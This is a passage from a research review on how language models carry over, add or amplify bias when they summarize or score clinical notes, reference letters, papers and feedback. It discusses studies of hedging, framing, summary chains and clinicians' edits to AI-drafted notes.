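The first remedy, increasing the models' reasoning, reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it. Scores still fell as the phrases accumulated, and the benefit of reasoning shrank when notes contained the most phrases, almost disappearing for Gemini on cirrhosis. Working through the case step by step is meant to give the objective findings more influence on the answer. It may help only partly because the model still starts from the history in the note, and even careful reasoning from "noncompliant" may lead it to recommend less treatment.

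The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide based on its rewrite. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and instructed the model to keep every relevant clinical fact and add nothing. This helped less than reasoning did, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues say rewriting had a weak effect because models struggle to identify stigmatizing language when asked, even though they react to it. The stigmatizing and neutral notes also differ in content, which suggests another explanation. A rewrite can at best change "no-showed" to "did not attend". It can't explain the absence by the difficult journey from the bus stop, because the stigmatizing note doesn't give that reason and the instructions forbid additions. To test this explanation, a clinician could rewrite the same notes under the same rules. If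 the models still offered less care, the cause would be the missing content, whereas if the clinician's rewrites restored the care, the cause would be the models' poor rewriting.

Rewriting is the part of this experiment most like summarizing, because a model wrote a new note and the decision was then based on that note. Even after a model tried to remove the biased wording, the patient could still receive less treatment than with the neutral note.

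### Physicians and models on the same cases

*Sense and Sensitivity* does compare models with human readers, but it varies the patient's wording. GPT-4o rewrote descriptions of patients' problems, including posts from an online medical forum, in either a "colorful" tone, which was more emotional or colloquial, or an "uncertain" tone, with hedges and anxious language. Ten physicians and five models, most from 2024, then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

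On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). The colorful tone cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16, much larger drops than the physicians'. MedGemma-27B, a medical model that was less accurate to begin with, never lost more than 4 points.

A rewrite might have changed the case itself, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over two changes of tone and two changes to the stated gender, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. This comparison favours the physicians because it selects cases on which they were stable as a group, without doing the same for the models. Still, two of the five models fell by 13 or 14 points, which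 seems too much for the selection to explain.

The models' errors were also the opposite of those in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the messages tended to increase this. A likely reason is that the messages are in the patient's voice rather than a clinician's. An anxious patient may sound urgent, whereas a clinician who writes "claims" tells the reader to discount what the patient says. Emotional or uncertain language does not always lead to less care, so a test on patients' messages can't replace a test on clinicians' notes.

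### Marks for hedged writing

Most of the available tests of how wording affects the scores models give are about hedging. Two experiments resemble the assessment of people and their work more closely than the earlier test on factual answers did.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 job-interview questions with a confident answer and a hedged answer that made the same points. Seven models marked sets of ten answers against a five-point rubric and then decided whether the candidate should advance. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about a fifth lower. (The abstract's 25.6% seems to be how much higher the confident answers scored.) The models' output described answers as lacking detail in about 90% of the hedged interviews the researchers analysed and 80% of the confident ones, although the two sets were meant to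 contain the same detail. Three methods of reducing the bias had mixed results, and in some models the preference for confident answers persisted or grew.

The connection between hedging and gender is much weaker than the effect of hedging on marks. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.3. Suppose the hedged answers in the experiment contained 50 more hedges per thousand words than the confident ones, and that marks fell in proportion. The women's extra 1.8 hedges would then lower their marks by 0.67 × 1.8 / 50 ≈ 0.02 points, far less than heavy hedgers of either sex would lose.

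Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test in *Style over Substance?*, using 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper. Six other models reviewed the versions separately and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10.

All six models gave the confident versions higher marks on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, and gave both versions equal marks for the rest. With a pass mark of 4.5, only the confident version passed for 21.0% of papers, and only the hedged version passed for 2.8%. The difference was much smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which marked the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the hedged version higher for 27%. Its marks also varied the most across repeated reviews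 of the same text.

Further tests suggest that hedges affected the marks more than confident wording did. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the marks from all three models tested, while removing emphatic words significantly changed the marks from only one. All three models gave the hedged versions lower marks than the original papers, but only two gave the confident versions significantly higher marks.

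The models did not react to every change of style, and gave almost the same marks to versions that imitated native and non-native English. To check that the experiment could have detected a preference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then gave the higher mark to the native-sounding version 6.8 times as often as to the non-native-sounding one. This check, which few bias studies include, makes the finding of no clear preference much more informative.

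The hedging was heavy, as it was in Huang and colleagues' longest lists of phrases. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. In an automated check, the hedged versions were also slightly less consistent with the originals than the confident versions were, although part of that difference disappeared once the researchers removed the hedges. Hedges are also claims about the evidence, so a reviewer who reads that a method "may" work learns something different from one who reads that it works, even if the results section is unchanged.

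For letters, these experiments suggest that hedged praise will get a lower score than plain praise. They provide much less evidence about hedged criticism. Anna's supervisor wrote that the missed deadline "may have been our fault", and a model that marks down uncertainty in general could count that remark against her, even though the supervisor meant it in her favour.

### Letters, reviews and teaching evaluations

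No one appears to have published a wording test in which models score reference letters, performance reviews or students' evaluations of their teachers, even though such applications exist. For example, Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues developed a ChatGPT-powered tool to evaluate letters for applicants to obstetrics and gynaecology training (*Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation*, 2024).

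Many studies examine student evaluations, but few examine bias in this way. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) mapped 421 studies that applied language-processing methods to students' comments on teaching. Of these, only 34 used large language models or related generative systems, 35 made bias an explicit objective, and 8 reported a formal measure of fairness.

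The closest evidence on whether models repeat words from a description of a person in their own writing comes from hiring. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) gave models matched résumés in which the female versions contained communal words and the male versions agentic ones. When the models gave written reasons for their decisions, 17% to 26% of the agentic adjectives about men and 5% to 30% of the warm adjectives about women were words the researchers had inserted, depending on the model and the setting. Some of these matches may be coincidental, since a model could have chosen the same adjective unprompted. The study also changed wording and gender together, so it can't show whether the models would have repeated a communal word as readily about a man.

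The wording of a request can also affect the reply. *It's How You Ask* (2026) added features more common in women's language, such as hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?"), to real workplace prompts. The models' replies became shorter, simpler and less formal. A manager who hedges when asking for help with an employee's review might get a shorter, simpler draft, though the experiment did not test this. It also changed the wording of requests, not of assessments of colleagues.

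Hedges would be straightforward to test in letters. A researcher could put "she needed direction" in one copy of Anna's letter and "I think she sometimes needed direction" in another, and compare the marks. Words such as "hard-working" and "brilliant" are harder to test because they make different claims. If a model gives the brilliant candidate a higher mark, the difference may accurately reflect what the letters say. The test works better when the researcher can make both phrases describe the same event. If an employee interrupted a meeting to settle an argument, one manager might write that she "took charge" and another that she "was abrupt". A model that marks the two reviews differently is responding to the managers' judgements of the same behaviour.

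*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of consumer complaints, has a design that researchers could adapt to test letters. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to preserve every fact. After an exploratory analysis, the researchers drew 1,000 new complaints and ran their final analysis on them only once, so they could not choose the method that gave the most striking result. However, each GPT model made decisions on its own set of rewrites, so a difference between the two could come from the rewriting or from the deciding. Giving every scoring model the same copies of the letters would avoid this problem.

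Such a test would also need enough letters to distinguish the effect of wording from variation between runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same scientific paper repeatedly, its marks had a standard deviation of 0.49 on the ten-point scale. With that much variation, a researcher who had each version of a letter marked once would need nearly 400 letters for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points, and more if the change affected some letters more than others.

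## Comparing source texts with what models write from them

A researcher can study what a model does with the judgements in an assessment by looking for the same feature in the source text and the summary. For example, the feature might be a phrase that casts doubt on a candidate in a letter about them. The summary may keep or remove such a phrase, or add one that the letter doesn't contain, for instance by turning "she often asked for feedback" into "needed frequent guidance". This method doesn't require altering names or rewriting notes, so an organisation can use it on its ordinary records.

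### Four outcomes

In the earlier invented example, doubtful phrases occurred in 30% of letters about women and 36% of the summaries of those letters. For men, the figures were 20% and 18%. With 1,000 letters about each group, the counts might look like this (women / men):

| | Doubt in summary | No doubt in summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt in letter | Carried over: 240 / 140 | Removed: 60 / 60 | 300 / 200 |
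| No doubt in letter | Added: 120 / 40 | Absent from both: 580 / 760 | 700 / 800 |
| Total | 360 / 180 | 640 / 820 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The carry-over rate $k$ is the share of doubtful letters whose summaries are also doubtful, here 240/300 = 80% for women and 140/200 = 70% for men. The addition rate $r$ is the share of doubt-free letters whose summaries contain doubt, here 120/700 ≈ 17% and 40/800 = 5%. If a share $p$ of the letters contains doubt, the share of summaries that do is

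$$q = kp + r(1-p).$$

When $k$ and $r$ are the same for both groups, the gap between their summaries is $(k-r)$ times the gap between their letters. Since $k-r$ can't exceed 1, the gap in percentage points can't grow. Amplification above 1 therefore means that the rates differ between the groups' letters. They can differ even if the model ignores names, for example when it drops hedges and one group's letters contain more hedged criticism.

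If the men's rates had applied to the women's letters, 0.7 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 24.5% of the women's summaries would have contained doubt, 6.5 points more than the men's. The actual gap was 18 points. Relabelling the women's letters as men's had lowered their figure from 36% to 32%, so the names account for 4 points. The other 7.5 points must come from something else in the women's letters, such as proxy terms or mild remarks that the model turns into doubts.

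A two-by-two table can still mislead if it only shows which documents mention a problem. Anna's supervisor mentioned a missed deadline to excuse her, and the summary turned it into a fault. A researcher counting mentions of missed deadlines would record this as a carry-over, although the summary reversed the supervisor's point. The researcher also needs to record whether each judgement is favourable or unfavourable, and to check that the summary raises the same doubt as the letter.

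Detection errors also matter more when the feature is rare. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of admission notes, or 250 in 10,000. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of the clean summaries of the other 9,750 notes, it would report about 98 additions the model never made. Someone should read the flagged additions before attributing them to the model.

### Physicians' ratings of notes and summaries

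*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a rating form, the PDSQI-9, whose results could fill in this table for medical records. Physicians use it to judge a model's summary of a patient's notes. Eight of its nine items cover qualities such as accuracy and brevity. For the ninth, they answer two yes-or-no questions, whether the notes contain stigmatizing language and whether the summary does.

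Under the form's accuracy rules, repeating a clinician's mistaken statement does not count as falsification. A summary that copied "noncompliant" from the notes could therefore get full marks for accuracy and still count as stigmatizing.

To test the form, the researchers had models summarize the notes of 200 patients, each with three to five earlier visits. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations. GPT-4o wrote half of the summaries, and Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B wrote a quarter each. The test required summaries of very different quality, so the researchers asked for errors in many of them. They gave the two smaller models only instructions to write badly and gave GPT-4o a random mixture of good and bad instructions.

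Across the eight scaled items, reliability was 0.867 on one measure and 0.575 on another, where 1 is perfect. The higher figure is for the average of several physicians' scores, so a hospital that has one physician rate each summary should expect reliability closer to the lower figure.

Neither figure covers stigmatizing language. On that item, the physicians agreed unanimously on 61% of the notes and 87% of the summaries. Unanimity is likely even by chance when almost everyone answers no. Five physicians who each answered yes at random for 9% of the notes and 3% of the summaries would all agree on about 62% of the notes and 86% of the summaries. The notes were also about nine times as long as the summaries, which gave the physicians more to disagree about.

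The study doesn't report how many answers were yes, so its results don't show how often the models kept, removed or added stigmatizing language. Even those counts wouldn't describe a normal product's summaries, because the researchers had partly sabotaged the ones in the study. The form is useful because it includes both questions about the same patient.

The junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes per evaluation. At that speed, rating the 10,000 notes per group needed to detect the racial gap that Himmelstein and colleagues found would take over 3,600 hours. The method would be more practical for checking a sample of an automatic detector's results. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a lexicon to make the same kind of comparison between AI drafts and the notes that clinicians finalized.

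### Changes in tone

Alessa and colleagues labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and found that summarizing changed the sentiment of about a fifth of texts. Including a neutral label raises the number of possible outcomes from four to nine and distinguishes a reversal between positive and negative from a loss of tone, where a positive or negative source becomes a neutral summary.

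| Model | Interviews changed | Reviews changed | Reviews: positive to neutral | Reviews: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 21.2% | 4.0% |

Outright reversals were rare, and in interviews they never exceeded 1%. The most common change to product reviews was from positive to neutral. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, changed 21.2% of all reviews in this way and only 1.6% from neutral to positive.

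With GPT-3.5, 11.3% of the interviews lost a negative label in the summary and 8.7% gained one. The share of negative texts therefore fell by only 2.6 points, and someone who compared only the totals might have concluded that the model changed few labels.

Some of these shifts may come from the labelling. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and it could label a text on the border between neutral and negative differently from its summary even if both had the same tone. Such errors would produce changes in both directions, much as in the interviews. They can't easily explain the results for Phi-3-mini's summaries of reviews, where shifts from positive to neutral were about 13 times as common as shifts from neutral to positive.

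One remedy Alessa and colleagues tried makes negative words less likely as the model writes. This could prevent a neutral text from turning negative, but in an assessment it could also remove criticism that the writer intended.

### Framing without a source measurement

Pastorino and Moosavi studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a recognisable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words or assigning responsibility. In one case, the human-written summary cited a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages. The model's summary did not mention a study and described South Africa as "hit by a growing scandal".

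Three GPT models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed. An expert in linguistics labelled 320 of them, consulting a second expert about uncertain cases. Where the models had voted "framed", the expert labels agreed 77.8% of the time. Where they had voted "not framed", the expert labels were nevertheless "framed" in 16.3% of cases. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the results. If the models call a share $v$ of a system's summaries framed, its corrected rate is

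$$0.778v + 0.163(1-v) = 0.163 + 0.615v.$$

Therefore, no system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%, and the correction shrinks every difference between systems by more than a third. The correction also assumes that the voting models make the same errors about every system, including other GPT models.

On the corrected measure, people framed 31% of their summaries of health and science articles and about 53% of their summaries of political news. Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, did so more often. Models trained further on the human-written BBC summaries framed less often than the same models without that training, so framing seems to depend partly on the examples a model learns from. Some small models framed less often than people did, but often because their summaries were poor.

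The comparison was with human-written summaries, not the articles, so these results can't show whether the slant in a framed summary came from the article or was added in summarizing.

A change of framing is group bias only if it affects groups unequally, and neither Alessa and colleagues nor Pastorino and Moosavi compared groups of people. A model that summarized one in five positive letters as neutral, at the same rate for women and men, would be inaccurate but would not favor either gender. A model could also produce unequal results without reacting to gender. Suppose letters about men contain strong praise and letters about women contain milder praise. If the model tones down every letter by the same amount, the men's summaries may remain positive while the women's become neutral.

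### What the model was given and what it made up

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate what a model adds from what its source contains, though it studied letters that models write rather than letters they summarize. The researchers took biographies from Wikipedia and swapped names and genders so that men and women had the same careers. They then asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, to write reference letters from these biographies. The models produced 6,028 and 4,228 usable letters, respectively.

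Wan and colleagues then used an entailment model, a program that tests whether one text follows from another, to compare every sentence of each letter with the whole biography. They classed sentences that did not follow from the biography as hallucinated, meaning that the language model had made them up. Other programs labelled sentences as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal.

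With both models, whole letters about men were significantly more agentic than those about women, and at least somewhat more positive and formal. Since the biographies matched, the models introduced this bias. Some of the sentences they invented contained familiar stereotypes, as when ChatGPT credited one man with "natural talent" and described a woman with the same biography as having an "easygoing nature".

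Wan and colleagues also concluded that the models amplified gender bias in the content they made up, but their tests don't establish this. They tested only whether invented sentences were more formal, positive or agentic than the full letter for men, and less so for women. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were significantly less agentic than the full letters. But the test for men gave a p-value of 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the difference ran strongly in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were less agentic too.

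For every trait and both models, the invented sentences also differ from the full letters in the same direction for men and women. To show amplification, the researchers would have had to find a larger gap between men and women in the invented sentences than in the supported ones.

"Hallucinated" is also a harsh word for much of this content. No biography can entail that someone is a joy to work with, so a letter written from a biography has to include invented opinions. The entailment check is more useful for summaries of existing letters, where the model doesn't need to invent anything. It should flag "has missed deadlines" in Anna's summary, because her supervisor mentioned only one missed deadline. It might well accept "needs direction", and it can't detect omissions, because it examines only the sentences the model wrote.

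Later work again found that models write differently about men and women, but the pattern looked less uniform. Kaplan (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, reports on 1,400 letters that ChatGPT wrote from little more than a name and a purpose, such as a research post or an award for a kind colleague. The model had no biography to draw on, so it could only introduce bias, not carry it over from a source. Under four of the six prompts, letters for women's names contained significantly more communal or doubt-raising language. But agentic and achievement language favoured men under some prompts and women under others. When Bohren and colleagues had a model write letters from matched résumés, the letters for men and women also differed in tone.

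### Summaries of many opinions

A model that summarizes colleagues' feedback on an employee, or students' feedback on a lecturer, also determines which opinions remain. If one colleague in eight calls the employee abrupt, a summary could give that view an eighth of the space, or give critics and admirers equal space. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) applied both standards to 13 models' summaries of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles. The models consistently gave centrist views too little space, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones.

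That study also measured whether a summary kept the sources' attitude towards the people and organisations it named, which is its closest measure to an assessment of a person. None of the remedies tested, from special prompts to having a model select the fairest summary, reliably improved this. Neither standard for dividing space is right for every purpose. An eighth of the space may be fair for the view of the one colleague who finds someone abrupt, but too little for the account of the one nurse who noticed that a patient had fallen.

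Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, distinguish lopsidedness in a single summary from a systematic lean across many. For each review $i$, an entailment model estimates how well the summary covers it. Subtracting the average for all reviews of that product gives $c_i$, which is positive if the summary favours the review. With $K$ kinds of review, such as positive, neutral and negative, the imbalance is

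$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|\,\text{mean of } c_i \text{ over reviews of kind } k\,\right|.$$

Equal coverage applies this formula to each summary separately, while coverage parity applies it once to all reviews of all products. If one employee's summary favours the critics by 8 points and another's favours the admirers by 8, the two cancel out in coverage parity, even though each summary is lopsided.

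On sets of eight Amazon reviews, three untuned models scored between 7.95 and 8.36 for equal coverage, which measures unfairness in individual summaries, and between 1.89 and 2.83 for coverage parity, which measures systematic lean across summaries. The scores are apparently in percentage points, and 0 is perfectly fair. Li and colleagues then trained the models to prefer fairer summaries. They created alternative summaries by removing a tenth of the reviews of an over- or underrepresented kind before the model summarized the rest. Training lowered the coverage parity scores to between 0.42 and 0.46, but the equal coverage scores only to between 6.18 and 6.87. Some unevenness is unavoidable when 50 words have to cover eight reviews. But an employee judged on one summary is still affected by its unevenness, even if another employee's summary errs in the opposite direction.

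In these studies a minority is usually a group with an uncommon opinion, not a demographic group. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized Americans' opinions, using 1,000 about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. A program trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion. Opinions scored lower when the people who held them believed that most Americans disagreed, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to pick out unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gaps.

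This gap may be fair, since a proportionate summary gives rare opinions less room. The scoring program's ratings of individual summaries also correlated with people's at only about 0.48. But the two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%, which suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Many people who felt outnumbered held quite common views and expressed them tentatively, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The researchers suggest that models overlook such contributions for being less confident or clear. If so, hedging could reduce a colleague's influence on a feedback summary, just as it lowered candidates' marks in the scoring experiments, but the study did not test this by varying the hedging.

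One simple remedy is to have the model count how many people hold each opinion before it writes. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found in *REFER* that prompts built around such frequencies made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. Smaller models may fail at the counting, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026).

### Summaries of summaries

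Care staff may summarize a record at each handover, and the next summary may draw on the last one instead of the original notes. The rates from the two-by-two table give a rough idea of what could happen to a group difference. If the carry-over and addition rates stay the same in every round and for both groups, the gap after $n$ rounds is

$$(k-r)^n \times \text{original gap}.$$

With $k = 0.8$ and $r = 0.05$, an inherited gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.4 after five rounds, and both groups approach a rate of $r/(1-k+r) = 20\%$. Under the same assumptions, bias that the model introduces accumulates. If the model adds doubt to 6% of doubt-free texts about women but only 5% of those about men, the women's rate approaches 23.1% instead of 20%, so a difference of less than one point in a single round grows to about three.

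What survives one round of summarizing is more likely to survive the next, so real summaries probably don't follow this pattern. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023), an early version of ChatGPT summarized a story, then its own summary, then that second summary. Most of the change came in the first round. After that, $k$ is close to 1 and $r$ is close to 0, so most of any inherited gap that survives the first summary remains.

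In one story used in the experiment, a wife goes out for drinks with friends and later cooks for a dinner at which her husband hopes to impress his boss. The model kept details that fitted gender stereotypes about 6 percentage points more often than details that did not. In another story, it mostly interpreted ambiguous details negatively, so that a man who takes an old woman's bag became a thief rather than a helper. This tendency is worrying in a program that reads care notes. But the model may have kept the stereotyped details because the dinner is central to the story. Swapping the husband and wife would have tested this. The experiment also used only one model, from January 2023, and ran each chain only five times.

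Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, the model had to pass on the important parts of the text it received. They tracked 26 details from an invented 195-word news article about library repairs. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived, but hedges had a half-life of one step, and quotations and percentages lasted only slightly longer. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader did not restore the lost details.

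A hundred steps is far more than any care record is likely to go through, and the article contained only two hedges. The early losses are relevant here because they match what happened to Anna's letter in a single summary.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Repetition made the hedged versions firmer and the emphatic ones weaker. On a 0-to-10 certainty scale, they began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The same effect in reference letters would narrow a group difference in hedging, but it would do so by discarding information about how sure each writer was. A supervisor who had watched a student for five years would end up sounding as confident as one who had only exchanged a few emails with them.

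Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that texts drifted more strongly towards a common form when the instructions were open-ended than when they were more constrained. Small changes can accumulate even in constrained tasks, as they did in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), where models only translated a text into other languages and back.

Readers may not notice the loss. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave people either the original texts or versions that had passed through 100 steps. Those who read the relayed versions found them more credible and polished, but recalled fewer of the facts and saw less balance between viewpoints.

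## Systems in use, human review and legal responsibility

A distorted summary can harm someone only if an organisation uses it to make a decision. Researchers have published much less about who uses these tools than about how the models behave, and much of the research on who uses them concerns related uses, such as screening job applicants.

### Where organisations use them

Lepone (2025) states in *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds*, a news report on Rickman's study, that more than half of England's local authorities use large language models in social work. The figure covers any such use, so it doesn't show how many authorities use the models to summarize case records, or which models they use.

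In hospitals, the best-documented tools are "ambient" ones, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it. University of California Irvine Health piloted two commercial ambient tools in its outpatient clinics between late 2023 and mid-2025. Programs that summarize a patient's existing notes are closer to this report's subject, but research on them mostly tests their quality and doesn't report how many people use them.

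*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation* (Sumner, Howell and colleagues, 2025) found 12 studies on residency selection, in which American hospitals choose doctors for specialist training. Nine used AI to predict interviews or rankings, and three analysed reference letters. The search ended in September 2023, too early to include much work on current models, and a study of a model does not prove that a hospital relies on it. No official or scholarly count of AI use in staff reviews appears to exist. The largest documented systems screen job applications. Workday, a supplier of personnel software, disclosed in a lawsuit that its platform had processed about 1.1 billion applications.

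Almost none of these deployments has a published bias audit. Rickman tested models on real care records but did not test any council's working system. At Irvine, researchers measured the wording of notes from a live system but did not compare groups of patients. Only 3 of the 12 residency studies examined the effect of demographic factors. *From Hire to Fire*, in the University of Miami Business Law Review, explains that New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using AI for certain employment decisions unless the tool has been audited for bias within the past year. But no published audit appears to have compared what a deployed tool wrote about different groups with what the human authors had written.

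### What clinicians changed in AI drafts

In the Irvine study, clinicians could insert up to four AI-drafted sections into a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan. They then edited the text and signed it. Zhou and colleagues collected 98,331 pairs of drafts and final sections, dropped the 32,034 in which the final section was empty, and searched the remaining 66,297 for 251 stigmatizing terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections.

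| | Term in final section | No term in final section | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in draft | 11,836 | 2,371 | 14,207 |
| No term in draft | 4,074 | 48,016 | 52,090 |
| Total | 15,910 | 50,387 | 66,297 |

Counting individual mentions, clinicians removed 4,014 and added 7,253. The researchers conclude that clinicians' editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language.

Clinicians added listed terms to more sections than they cleared because almost four times as many draft sections had no listed term as had one. But they cleared sections at a higher rate, removing every listed term from 17% of the sections that had one and adding a term to 8% of those that had none. At these rates, editing would raise the share of sections with a listed term if that share started below about 32%, and lower it if it started above.

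It also matters a good deal which words they were.

| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final sections |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | fewer than 40 | 1,148 |
| refused | fewer than 40 | 167 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

"Control" and "believes" make up 52% of all mentions in the drafts. Many of these are probably harmless, as in "blood pressure is under good control" or "she believes the rash began on Monday". The increase during editing is larger without these two words, because their mentions fell by 7% while mentions of all the others rose by 42%.

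Much of that rise comes from "states" and "apparently". Clinicians may use "states", like "reports", to express doubt or just to record who said something. "Apparently" sounds more sceptical, though a doctor could also use it to mention a scan at another hospital that they haven't seen. The rise is about 17% when these two words are also excluded. Plainly judgemental additions were rare. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian", a medical phrase for a patient who gives a muddled account, 11 times.

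The share of flagged sections rose more in the assessment and plan (from 18.1% to 21.9%) than in the history (from 28.5% to 30.3%). This makes sense if clinicians were adding their own opinions, since they record those in the assessment.

### What the Irvine figures can't show

Nobody measured the conversations, so the data can't show where the word "refused" in a draft came from. The patient may have said "I refused the injection", or may have said "I'd rather wait" and the model supplied the judgement. Zhou and colleagues propose tracing terms from the audio through the transcript to the final note, which would show where each one entered.

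Even that would not measure inherited or introduced bias as defined here, because the study did not compare patients by race, sex, age or insurance. The 21.4% describes only how often certain words occur. The results also combine two vendors and all specialties within one health system.

Another problem is that the final section was empty in a third of the original pairs. Some clinicians may never have wanted that section, but others may have deleted a draft because they disliked it. If so, the study leaves out the cases where clinicians removed the whole draft.

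The study also doesn't compare these notes with notes written without AI. The clinicians who added 7,253 mentions to drafts might have used more such language if they had written without a draft, in which case the tool would have reduced the total. Or they might have used less, because a draft containing "uncontrolled" could encourage them to keep the word. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future research compare notes from before and after adoption.

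The finding is discouraging for human review as a safeguard, but not conclusive. Clinicians left all the listed terms in place in about three-quarters of flagged sections, which was correct if most of those terms were harmless. They also had other things to check. Zhou and colleagues cite a test of ambient tools in which transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per note and about a fifth of the errors reached the note itself. The study does establish that reviewers bring their own vocabulary, so an organisation can't assume that their edits will only remove listed terms.

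Unlike most readers of summaries, Irvine's reviewers had also been present at the consultations being summarized. A clinician who remembers the consultation can see that "refused" is too strong, but a selection committee reading about Anna can catch the error only by checking her letter.

### Whether readers go back to the source

Time is the obvious obstacle to human review. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated English general-practice records, clinicians took over seven minutes on average to read and absorb a patient's notes, while a standard appointment lasts ten minutes.

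Reading a summary instead of the original text can change people's decisions. According to UC San Diego's press release *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, which makes purchase about 1.6 times as likely, not "32% more likely" as the press release says. The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, so the experiment doesn't show how much an average summary affects decisions.

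Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how people rate products after reading both an AI summary and customer reviews. Their 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, they read the description, then either the summary or the reviews, then the other, and gave a rating at each stage. Some summaries were positive and some negative, and they sometimes contradicted the reviews.

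Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the AI summaries did not outweigh the reviews overall, and participants sided more with the reviews when the two conflicted. Reading order mattered most. A summary had more influence when people read it first, whereas the reviews had a similar influence in either position and could displace an opinion people had already formed from the summary. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more, so asking staff whether they rely on summaries may not reveal how much they do.

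This is fairly good news for anyone who opens Anna's letter. However, participants in this experiment had to read the reviews, and the contradictions were blatant, such as a camera whose picture quality was excellent in one text and poor in the other. Anna's summary and letter share most of their words but differ in hedges and context, and a hurried reader could easily miss those differences. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it.

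Some people feel little need to check AI summaries. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people tried an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature that forced them to stop at checkpoints. When asked, after only a short session, about trusting its summaries without further checking, 22 chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. These answers reflect their stated attitudes and don't show what they actually checked. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries stressing benefits were more persuasive among readers with more trust in AI.

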